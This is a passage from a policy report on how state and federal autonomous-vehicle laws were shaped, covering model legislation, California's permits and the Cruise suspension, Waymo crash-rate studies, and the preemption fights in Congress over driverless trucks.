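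The reporters also interviewed more than 50 sponsors. About half knew they had sponsored model legislation, but 20 didn't know where their bill came from or said they had written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative who had signed on to 72 copied bills, said colleagues seek co-sponsors with short memos that leave out a bill's text and its author. Others defended the practice. "This is how all laws are written," said Allison Anderman, a lawyer at a gun-control group that itself deals in model bills.

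*Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, estimates that legislators derived 10,370 bills from one leading business group's model legislation between 1995 and 2013, and that 1,573 of them, or about 15 percent, passed.

*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) used a leaked ALEC document that listed 231 laws based on ALEC's models in 1995. Companies then and later valued the access ALEC gave them. In the period the article describes, a company paid annual dues of $7,000 to $25,000, while a legislator paid $50 and received finished bills, research help and expert witnesses. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled bringing ALEC's ideas home to "disguise them a little bit."

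Hertel-Fernandez combined the list with a survey of how legislators spent their time. In his model, the state whose legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy would enact 14 ALEC bills in the year, and the state whose legislators spent the largest share would enact about two. The median state enacted three. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as free staff work would predict this pattern, since legislators with the least help of their own benefit most from it.

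Hertel-Fernandez also argues that low capacity matters most where legislators already favor business. The predicted gap between the least and most professional legislatures was eleven bills in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. But the study covered only 49 states, and the statistical term that tests this difference was much smaller than its standard error, so the evidence for this claim is weak. ALEC also compiled the list, and it had a reason to claim success.

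Hansen and colleagues found a similar pattern in copying between states. They examined nearly 400 bills on 12 policies from 1982 to 2014 and compared each new law with the most similar one from an earlier state. They predicted that a law from California, whose legislature is more professional, would score 20.7 points lower for similarity on a 100-point scale than one from New Hampshire, or about 14 points lower using another index of professionalism. They thought the most likely reason was a lack of money for staff, but did not consider this conclusive. Copying without enough staff to check the text can also spread mistakes. Missouri's governor vetoed one bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model bill.

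*Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022) compares more than 2,400 state bills with more than 1,000 model bills and finds that legislators wrote their own text or borrowed from other states more often than they copied outside groups' model bills. The bills all challenged national policies, so the finding may not apply to laws on a new product whose maker has most of the expertise. A state that borrows from another state may also be copying a company indirectly, if the first state used the company's draft.

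### Why states adopt self-driving car laws

Most research on how laws spread covers only whether and when a state adopted a policy. As an LSE blog post (2015) points out, such studies can't show how closely a law follows an outside group's model. Most research on self-driving cars has this limitation.

*Policy Learning and the Diffusion of Autonomous Vehicle Policy* (2024) combines interviews with a statistical comparison of pairs of states. It finds substantial evidence that states learned from each other, with help from intergovernmental organizations and private companies. That fits California's use of Nevada's law as a precedent in 2012, when Google was lobbying in both states. But "learning" can mean studying another state's results or hearing about that state from a company's lobbyist, and the difference matters when judging who shaped the law.

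States also compete for business. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) argues that different state rules raise companies' costs but also give them leverage over states that want to attract them. Google and GM both used this leverage by raising the prospect of jobs.

*Deciphering Autonomous Vehicle Regulations with Machine Learning* (2024) looks for traits associated with making a human backup driver optional in the 48 contiguous states. States with more road deaths per person and lower population density tended to make one optional, but overall political leaning had no significant link to the choice. The models predicted poorly, which is unsurprising with 48 cases and dozens of candidate traits. The article also cites an earlier study by Alnajjar and colleagues in which more fatal crashes were associated with less permission for testing. The two studies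 measured different outcomes, but together they give little support to the idea that dangerous roads lead states to welcome driverless cars.

The same article reports that the state laws generally barred cities from banning automated vehicles or imposing their own taxes and fees on them. Robotaxi companies had sought this clause in Michigan. It could have spread through company drafts, copying between states or a common view that one set of rules is better than many, and the number of states that adopted it isn't enough to tell which.

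None of these studies measures how much of the laws' text came from company drafts, and no one appears to have done for self-driving cars what Wen did for ride-hailing. GM's bill would be a good place to start, because its original text is public and legislators introduced versions of it in several states. Google's influence in Nevada would be harder to measure, because the public record contains no full company draft to compare with the 2011 statute.

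## California's driverless permits and the Cruise suspension, 2018–2026

California has one of the longest records of how driverless-car rules work once companies operate under them, which comparing the rules' texts can't show. In October 2023 the state suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, after a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street.

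### From driverless testing to paid rides

The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a vehicle is safe enough for public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it. A company needs the department's permit before it can apply to the commission, according to *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a draft ruling by a member of the commission.

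The department began accepting applications for driverless testing and for deployment in April 2018. The commission followed with pilot programs, in which companies could carry passengers but not charge them, and in 2020 it created deployment programs that allowed fares. A company that wants to run a driverless taxi service now needs several approvals:

| Permission | Who grants it | What the company supplies |
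|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | The department | A communication link to the car, a plan for dealing with police and firefighters, and notice to local authorities |
| Driverless passenger pilot | The commission | The department's testing permit and a statement that the cars have had time on California roads |
| Deployment | The department | Evidence from testing, and the car's operating limits, such as area, speed and weather |
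| Driverless passenger deployment | The commission | The department's deployment permit, a map of the service area and a passenger safety plan |

The commissioners vote on a company's first driverless deployment, but their staff can approve later expansions. In January 2026 Waymo asked to extend its service to more of Northern and Southern California, and staff approved the request on August 14, according to their approval letter (CPUC, 2026). The decision expanded Waymo's territory from 6 counties to 18, according to *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an R Street Institute opinion piece that favors the company.

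The manufacturer supplies most of the evidence at every step. Under the 2018 rules, a manufacturer applying to deploy its vehicles certified that it had tested them and was satisfied that they were safe. Rules adopted in April 2026 also require the manufacturer to write a safety case, a document that explains how the vehicle works and backs its claims with evidence. The law firm Covington (2026) advised clients that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas chosen by the department, which evaluates it and may hire outside experts. Some commenters objected that the requirement went further than the industry's usual definition of a safety case, but the department kept it.

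The rules give the department a lot of discretion. They let it judge whether a testing application is "sufficient," and they do not define the "unreasonable risk" that a deployed vehicle must not pose. But the department's reviewers begin with the company's own argument and choice of evidence, so the quality of their review depends on whether they can tell what is missing.

### The August 2023 vote

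On August 10, 2023, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at all hours (Los Angeles Times, *Massive expansion of driverless robotaxis approved for San Francisco*, 2023). Until then, Cruise could charge for driverless rides only at night and in part of the city, and Waymo could charge only when a safety driver was in the car.

San Francisco had opposed the commission's approach for years. The SFMTA and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority had challenged the 2020 program in their *Application for Rehearing of Decision 20-11-046*. Before the 2023 vote, the city's transit, fire and police departments complained about robotaxis that had stopped traffic, blocked buses or obstructed emergency vehicles, and city officials asked for a delay. The commission replied that both companies had met the existing requirements. Its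 president, Alice Busching Reynolds, said the commission had to decide on the evidence and within "the proper scope of our authority."

This division of authority meant that neither agency was clearly responsible for the city's complaint. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may not endanger anyone inside it, so a license concerned mainly with passengers does not address the problem well. The city could describe the problem to both agencies, but it could not withhold a permit itself.

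One of the three commissioners in the majority, John Reynolds, had been a lawyer at Cruise before the governor appointed him. His old job is a fair reason to ask about influence, but it does not prove that it changed his vote. The city filed motions asking the commission to reverse its decision, according to Faegre Drinker's *2023 Legislative and Regulatory Developments Affecting Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Baker writes that Waymo's authorization has since survived a legal challenge.

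A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck. The department asked Cruise to cut its fleet in half during its investigation, and the company agreed.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, then drove off. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran over her before stopping. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It then tried to pull the car out of traffic, as Cruise had designed it to do after some crashes, and dragged the woman, who was still underneath, about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

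| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 3, 2023 | Cruise met with the department and the Highway Patrol and showed them video of the crash |
| October 13 | The department received the full video |
| October 24 | The department suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits |
| November | Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, and its chief executive resigned |
| June 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay the commission $112,500 for withholding information |
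| September 2024 | Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine |
| December 2024 | GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business |

The department and Cruise gave different accounts of the October 3 meeting. In its suspension order, the department said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose any later movement. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown officials the whole video.

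The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that employees had intended to play the full video rather than describe what it showed, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. It did not find that they had set out to deceive regulators. But more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meeting, and those who attended did not mention it. Cruise paid for the investigation, which is a reason for caution about the finding on intent. The firm still harshly criticized Cruise's leaders for an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

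The permit gave California real power over Cruise. The department stopped the company's driverless cars 22 days after the crash because it found that they were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Under the commission's rules, this automatically suspended Cruise's passenger service, and the company never carried paying passengers in San Francisco again. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, trivial compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Losing access to its main market hurt the company far more. The suspension may not have been decisive, however, because GM cited the time and money needed to expand the business and growing competition when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

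The permit was much less useful for getting facts to the state. Officials saw the crash on a video call that Cruise ran, and they waited ten days for the full recording. The state could punish a company for a misleading account, but only after someone discovered that it was misleading. If the department had received the complete recording immediately after any crash with an injury, there would have been no dispute over what Cruise showed at a meeting. This information capture happened in a state with some of the strictest permits in the country.

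### New rules after Cruise

California passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024 to address the problem that police could not ticket a car with no driver. Since July 1, 2026, officers who see a violation have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance," and Covington says the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. The notice carries no fine of its own and is mainly useful as a record from the police rather than the company.

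The same year, state senator Dave Cortese proposed letting cities require permits for robotaxi services and limit the services' hours and fleet sizes. The Senate passed his bill, SB 915, but he withdrew it in the Assembly that summer. California cities therefore still could not require such permits, a power that Michigan had expressly denied its own cities in 2016.

The department's April 2026 rules were broader. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes their main changes for ordinary cars:

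- A company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for driverless deployment.
- It must report system failures, hard braking, stalled vehicles and total miles driven.
- It must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can order vehicles out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.
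- The department can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or operation in bad weather without suspending the whole permit.

The mileage requirement is a lower barrier to entry than the million miles Michigan had demanded of companies that did not already sell cars. The new reports are also more useful than counts of disengagements, because they give the total miles driven, which makes it possible to calculate a crash rate. The department had to ask Cruise to shrink its fleet in 2023, but it can now order a company to do so.

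The commission opened its own rulemaking in August 2025. Baker's draft, issued in September 2026, records what each side wanted:

| Question | Companies | Cities, airports and unions | Baker's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who restores a suspended permit? | Waymo wanted staff to have this power | San Francisco's transit agency and airport wanted to confine staff to pilots with safety drivers, and only if the suspension did not involve safety or misleading the commission | Staff may restore it once the company shows that the problem is solved |
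| Must companies publish their operating limits? | Waymo, Zoox, Volkswagen and Tesla opposed new disclosure | Los Angeles, Santa Monica, San Francisco and others favored it | Yes, in general terms, for more of the programs |
| May driverless pilots serve airports? | Waymo, Zoox, Lyft and Tesla said yes, if the airport agreed | Airports wanted written consent made public; unions wanted data on trips | Yes, with written consent and a safety plan |

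The companies lost on disclosure but largely won on reinstatement. The cities' proposal would have barred staff from deciding a case like Cruise's, whereas the draft lets staff choose whether to refer an unresolved factual dispute to the commissioners. Hale (2026), in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*, reported on December 8 that the commission had voted 5–0 to allow robotaxi service at airports.

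This process was much more open than the one that produced Michigan's bills. The draft lists each party's comments and gives reasons for most of its choices, so a reader can see who asked for what. Local officials and ride-hail drivers still wanted more than a chance to comment, and in October they called on the commission to hand control to local leaders, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

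### Blocked streets and the Mullin bill

In December 2025 a power outage stalled Waymo's cars across San Francisco (KALW, *New federal bill would create safety regulations for driverless cars*, 2026). On July 4, 2026, many more sat idle in heavy holiday traffic. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) describes cars that stalled, ran out of battery and needed towing.

In 2025, Mayor Daniel Lurie had welcomed Waymo onto Market Street, which is closed to private cars. After the blockages, he wrote to the state's transportation secretary to ask for new standards, including proof that the cars could handle large crowds and unusual traffic, KQED reported. On July 28 he publicly supported a federal bill by Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat whose district lies south of the city. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*,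 called this a notable step for a mayor who had promoted Waymo's growth as good for the city's economy and image.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026) would require companies to give emergency crews a guide to moving, disabling and towing their vehicles. Companies would have to staff a 24-hour hotline and answer within 30 seconds. A government agency could tell them to keep their vehicles out of an area for up to 72 hours, and they would have two minutes to comply. The guide would also have to explain how responders can obtain a company's data and video after a collision, the information at issue in the Cruise case.

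Waymo supported the federal robotaxi bill. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026), officials said the company already followed many of its provisions, and the fire chief said much of it was already in place in the city. The bill's response times match those in California's rules, so it would require little change from Waymo there while holding its competitors to the same times everywhere. Stigler's theory would predict such support, but a hotline is a weak barrier to entry, and fire departments want it too.

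An earlier bill from Rep. Kevin Mullin would do more to inform officials, because it would require companies to report crashes that injure people outside the vehicle and unplanned stops that affect emergency crews or public transit. Mullin's office notes that NHTSA weakened its own reporting requirements for automated vehicles in 2025.

California also passed Senate Bill 1246 in 2026. Starting in 2028, it will allow local penalties of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). This gives cities some power to punish a company, though only after a long delay, but they still cannot refuse it permission.

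### The freeway ban

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety." KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that earlier restrictions and corrections, imposed after similar incidents in May, had not solved the problem.

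Waymo called the events "largely isolated incidents" and said that nobody was hurt on Highway 101. It also stopped carrying passengers on freeways in other states, which California's order did not cover. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company must show it can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before the department lifts the ban.

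The department restricted Waymo within a week of the first incident, even though Waymo was the largest robotaxi company in the country and the commission's staff had approved its expansion only three months earlier. The narrower power helped, because the department could take the cars off freeways without ending service on city streets. The department also had sources besides Waymo this time, since police officers were involved in the second incident and another driver had filmed it.

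After an incident at a San Diego trolley station, transportation officials there called for more local control of driverless vehicles (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

### How driverless crash rates compare with human ones

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, published in July 2026, reports a study of about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo and 222 billion miles by human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

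The crashes were difficult to compare because companies had to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes on public roads, which left 736 crashes with the automation engaged. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 percent of these, including 64 involving Waymo cars with no driver.

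That works out to about 1.3 crashes per million miles. The institute found this rate to be 68 percent below that of human drivers, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200 such crashes instead of 64, so a few debatable judgments could not explain the gap.

| Comparison | Waymo's rate against human drivers |
|---|---|
| All four cities | 68% lower |
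| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |
| Crashes with injuries | 81% lower |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 85% lower |

Streetsblog USA (2026) pointed out that the smaller gap in San Francisco may reflect how inconsistently people report crashes to the police. Waymo's own figures are more favorable than the institute's overall result, with the company claiming 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries. A 2024 study that the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims. These studies measure different things, but the institute's independent result makes the general pattern of fewer crashes hard to dismiss.

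The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways during the study period, although 22 percent of the crashes human drivers report to the police happen there. The study therefore cannot be used to answer the question that led to the November ban. Robotaxis also often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt, but this is little evidence of how well the cars drive. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, made a similar objection to Waymo's figures, saying that 45 percent of the crashes the company reports involve no passengers. And 50 million miles is far too few to compare deaths, since Americans die on the road at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles.

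The institute could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily disclosed its driverless miles. Other companies, including Cruise, did not, so in the same study the institute counted 50 reportable crashes by Cruise cars but could not calculate their crash rate. The institute's president, David Harkey, said the current data collection system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

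### A good record and a fair process

Crash rates measure one result of California's rules. If robotaxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, the public has gained from the law that let them operate, and anyone who claims that industry captured that law has to explain what the public lost. The loss could be something crash rates leave out, such as blocked ambulances. It could also be better reporting or more power for cities, if different rules would have provided either with the same safety. Carpenter and Moss would call this second case weak capture.

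The fairness of the process depends on what officials knew when they decided, who else they heard from and whether the companies had undue influence. Later safety figures cannot show whether it was fair. On August 10, 2023, the same commissioners approved both Waymo and Cruise, using the same procedure and after hearing the same objections from San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits 75 days later, while Waymo went on to build the safety record that the institute measured.

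## State and federal bills on robotaxis and driverless trucks, 2024–2026

By April 2026, 26 states had authorized companies to deploy automated vehicles on public roads, according to a map in MultiState's *States Ramp Up Autonomous Vehicle Laws as Deployment Expands* (2026). The other 24 had authorized only testing or nothing. Automated vehicles may still be legal in a state that has not authorized them if its vehicle code does not address them.

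Robotaxi companies still had no clear right to operate in New York or Illinois, which contain two of the country's three largest cities. Driverless trucks cross state lines, and unions were asking one legislature after another to require a human on board.

### Waymo and Uber in New York

In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services outside New York City. Waymo wanted to operate both in the city and elsewhere in the state. Unions representing taxi drivers and transit workers opposed the plan, and Hochul abandoned it early in the legislative process.

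In the same session, Hochul and the legislature passed most of the changes to car insurance law that Uber wanted. Jefferson (2026), in *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, compares what the companies spent, using state filings:

| Who spent the money, January–June 2026 | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens for Affordable Rates, a group backed by Uber | Lobbying on insurance, nearly all of it advertising | $12.7 million |
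| The same group's political committee | Support for Hochul in her primary | $12.0 million |
| Uber, apart from $9.1 million it gave the group | Lobbying | $1.2 million |
| Waymo | Lobbying | $1.1 million |
| New York State Trial Lawyers Association | Lobbying | $0.7 million |

Two of the three parts of Hochul's insurance plan became law. One narrowed the definition of "serious injury," which determines when a crash victim can sue for pain and suffering. The other barred drivers who were more than half at fault from recovering damages. In the final negotiations, Hochul dropped the third part, which would have changed how several at-fault parties share liability.

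Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group, a watchdog, told Jefferson that Uber "spent as much as it had to spend in order to win." The two cases can't establish that spending decided the outcome, because the companies' plans also affected different groups. Uber's plan gave motorists across the state hope of lower premiums, and the people it hurt most were future crash victims, who couldn't yet know they would be affected. Waymo's plan threatened professional drivers, who knew what they could lose and had unions to represent them. Stigler's theory, in which small organized groups defeat large unorganized ones, could explain both results even if the companies had spent the same amount.

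The totals are also hard to interpret because of their timing. Waymo had less reason to keep spending once Hochul had given up on robotaxis, so its low six-month total may be partly a result of the defeat. The trial lawyers, who opposed the insurance plan, spent less than Waymo, but one of the plan's three parts still failed.

In January, Governor Hochul's press office emailed Streetsblog talking points defending the insurance plan, with an Uber spokesperson still copied on the thread. This reveals more about Uber's influence than the company's spending does. It shows that the governor's staff and Uber worked together on the message, though not who wrote the proposal.

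### The Illinois pilot

General Motors found sponsors for its bill in Illinois, among other states, in 2017. In 2026, state representative Kam Buckner proposed a pilot program to test how robotaxis might operate there. He described it as "a very controlled program with a certain number of cars," whose data would help the state decide on a permanent policy. On November 16, a day before the legislature's short autumn session, Shepherd (2026) reported in *Driverless Waymos still not a reality in Chicago* that the bill was stuck in the House Rules Committee.

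Human drivers had been using Waymo's cars to map Chicago since February, which required no new law. The company also appealed to the public. *It's time to bring safer rides to Illinois* (2026), a paid advertisement on the Illinois government news site Capitol Fax, repeated Waymo's claim of 95 percent fewer serious crashes and asked readers to "help bring Waymo to Illinois." It linked to a campaign page but did not mention Buckner's bill or its limits on the number of cars. Uber had been able to rally its existing riders against hostile officials, but Waymo had no riders in Chicago and had to persuade people who had never used its service.

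The advertisement appeared on November 24, after the session's scheduled dates, so the company was evidently still campaigning for permission as December began.

The Service Employees International Union, which helped pass a law that spring allowing Illinois ride-hailing drivers to unionize, estimates that each automated vehicle replaces about four jobs. At that rate, a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars would replace about 2,000 jobs. Waymo promised "hundreds" of full-time jobs. The union's estimate comes from an interested party and Waymo's figure includes no fleet size, but they suggest that the new jobs, which would go to different people, would not make up for the old ones.

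The Active Transportation Alliance, which campaigns for walking, cycling and public transit, thought robotaxis could help people on Chicago's South and West Sides, where long stretches have no trains or buses. But it worried about added traffic and wanted cities to keep some control, which many earlier state laws had taken away.

### Driverless trucks and the human on board

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in driverless vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, backed both bills, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them. Newsom wrote, about the first bill, that the Department of Motor Vehicles already had enough authority to regulate the trucks. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

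The vetoes gave the truck companies what they wanted, but majorities in two legislatures had sided with the unions, and a later governor might sign the next bill. In August 2026, Teamsters California also sued the department over its new regulations, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026).

The industry says that driverless trucks would save lives and relieve a shortage of drivers. In a letter to Congress, the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (2026) cited a federal projection that freight activity will grow by half by 2050, and argued that automation would help meet the demand and lower costs for shippers and consumers. The shortage argument may understate the threat to jobs. If driverless trucks are cheaper to run, freight companies will have reason to use them even on routes where drivers are easy to find.

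According to the letter, the association's members have driven more than 360 million autonomous miles on public roads. This total includes robotaxis, so it is weak evidence about trucks, which are far heavier and do much of their driving on highways. Waymo's favorable crash record doesn't show how safe driverless trucks are there, since it comes from cars that stayed off freeways.

Opponents of driverless trucks often compare them with airliners. In Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress*, a truck driver named Wood, who had worked in aviation for more than 20 years, pointed out that commercial aircraft have been automated for decades but still need at least two pilots. Some Republicans agreed, including Bernie Moreno, an Ohio senator and former auto dealer, who asked, "would you fly a plane with no pilots?" in an interview that Rep. Kevin Mullin's office reposted as *Lawmakers want driverless vehicle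 rules in transportation bill* (2025). He called driverless vehicles bad public policy, "especially around truck drivers." The comparison has limits, because a truck in trouble can usually stop, unlike an aircraft. But a truck stopped on a highway is also dangerous, and federal law already had a rule about stopped trucks for that reason.

A federal rule requires the driver of a stopped truck to put warning triangles or similar devices at three places on the road within ten minutes, which a truck with nobody in it cannot do. In October 2025, federal regulators granted a temporary waiver that let automated trucks use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead. Driverless-truck companies wanted Congress to make this permanent. Their association argued that beacons are also safer for human drivers, who would no longer have to walk beside moving traffic. The old rule had blocked driverless trucks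 by accident, and the industry's proposed change would allow beacons without requiring them.

### Federal preemption, 2017–2026

A federal law could override state requirements for a human on board, and the industry had sought federal preemption for years. In June 2017, a Reuters report in Carrier Management described 14 draft bills by House Republicans. The drafts would have barred states from regulating the design and testing of self-driving cars. They would also have barred federal regulators from requiring companies to get approval before deploying the technology, a requirement the Obama administration had raised and the industry had opposed. The Transportation Department could have exempted up to 100,000 vehicles a year from safety rules written for vehicles with human controls. The drafts would also have made crash data and test reports that companies gave federal regulators confidential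 business information.

Reuters called the package a victory for General Motors, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Tesla, among others. GM and Waymo opposed each other in state legislatures that year, but both wanted Congress to limit what states could require of any company.

The House passed a version of the package that September, but the Senate never passed a companion bill. Two later bills took up the cause in 2026:

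| | 2017 House draft | SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | BUILD America 250 Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main vehicles covered | Self-driving cars | Automated vehicles generally | Heavy trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles |
| Effect on state law | Bars state rules on design and testing | Preempts state laws on automated vehicles | Lets a federal agency set aside particular state safety rules |
| Federal safety check | No approval before use | A new kind of federal safety standard | A safety case that the manufacturer certifies itself |
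| Progress | The House passed a version | A subcommittee approved it 12–11 | A committee approved it 62–2 |

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act in January 2026. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as what would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of these vehicles. The bill would also let manufacturers leave out steering wheels and other manual controls. According to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), an industry group representing Waymo and other companies pushed for the bill, and unions resisted it. In statements that Briceno quoted for Fox News, Tesla and Honda supported the bill, and Honda said it wanted "a single national standard."

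Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Dingell withdrew her sponsorship before the February 10 vote and then voted no. Every Democrat on the subcommittee opposed the bill, objecting to what Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) described as premature preemption of the states. Dingell still expected the two parties to agree on a law eventually. In May the full committee approved a separate vehicle safety bill with no major provisions on automated vehicles.

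### What the truck clause would preempt

The truck provisions advanced further because they were part of a bill both parties wanted, which would fund roads and transit with $580 billion over five years. They began as a separate bill by Vince Fong, a California Republican. The stated purpose of the *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (Office of Rep. Vince Fong, 2025) is to clarify the preemption of state laws that require a human occupant in an automated commercial vehicle.

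The clause in the larger bill is less direct. Under the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS BUILD America 250 Section by Section*, it amends an existing law on truck safety so that the law also covers commercial vehicles with automated driving systems. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) explains how that law works. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, can set aside a state rule only if the rule is "additional to or more stringent than" a federal regulation and meets at least one of three conditions:

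- it has no safety benefit;
- it is incompatible with the federal regulation;
- it would place an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce.

If California passed a law requiring a person in every driverless truck, the law would stand under the federal bill unless the agency ruled against it. The agency would first have to open a proceeding and find that the law went beyond federal regulations. It would then have to find, for instance, that making trucks from Arizona pick up a driver at the border was an unreasonable burden. A trucking company could not itself use this provision to sue California.

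The agency has seldom used this power. The best-known case was in 2018, when it preempted California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. But the court deferred to the agency's reading of the statute under a doctrine that no longer exists, so a similar decision would now be harder to defend in court.

Sidley, a law firm, calls the preemption narrow. Jacobin's *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* says that the provision would block states from setting safety standards for these vehicles. Sidley's reading fits the wording better, but the firm warns that an energetic regulator could use the power much more often, so the effect on states would depend on who runs the agency. Most robotaxis would be unaffected because the truck provisions cover only vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds and those that carry many passengers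 or hazardous materials.

### The federal duties for truck makers

The bill would give the Transportation Department two years to write a safety standard for automated commercial vehicles. A manufacturer would have to make a safety case that its vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, list other duties (despite the title, only a committee had passed the bill):

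- Companies would have to report crashes, much as a federal order already requires.
- A human would have to be on board when the vehicle carries mainly children or hazardous materials that require warning signs.
- A system that still needs a person ready to take over would have to have one in the driver's seat.
- Remote drivers would have to be licensed for commercial vehicles and work from within the United States, and their monitoring time would count toward federal limits on driving hours.

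If the system needs no human backup, the manufacturer would normally take on a driver's legal duties for operating the vehicle. For trucks, this would settle who holds those duties, which Michigan's law had left unclear.

The weak point is that the manufacturer writes the safety case and then certifies its own compliance, which was Wood's main objection in Overdrive. Marc Scribner of the Reason Foundation, which favors free markets, defended the flexible approach to Reason (2026) by saying that experts do not yet agree on a suitable performance standard or how to test for it. That is a good argument against a fixed test, but not against requiring approval from someone outside the company. California officials, by contrast, evaluate a robotaxi company's safety case before they grant a deployment permit.

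### Who asked for it, and where it stands

Automated vehicle companies were increasing their lobbying in February while Congress drafted the road bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *AV Industry Boosts Lobbying While Congress Drafts Highway Bill* (2026). Three days before the committee vote, the industry association wrote to the committee's leaders in "strong support." It praised the beacons and the plan for national performance standards, and thanked Fong by name, but did not mention preemption. The association represents GM, Ford, Waymo, Uber, Lyft and Zoox, including companies that had fought one another over Michigan's bill.

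None of this proves that a company drafted the clause. Office of Rep. Vince Fong's *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026) credits his earlier bill. Trucking Dive reported that the committee's leaders, Republican Sam Graves and Democrat Rick Larsen, took more than 18 months to agree on the whole package. Several of its provisions could help labor, including the licensing rules for remote staff, training grants for drivers and mechanics, and union seats on a committee that would advise on the detailed rules.

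Congress missed its goal of enacting the bill by September 30, when the existing road funding law expired. Instead, it extended the old programs through December 11 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). Democrats then won the House in November. Transportation for America, a campaign group, urged them to abandon the bill, mainly because it favored highways over transit. Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, replied that they would not start from scratch because there was too little time. Wilson (2026) reported the exchange in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* on November 18, when the bill had still not become law. A new Congress would have to reintroduce it, but Larsen's answer suggests that much of the text would return.

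### The argument about a patchwork

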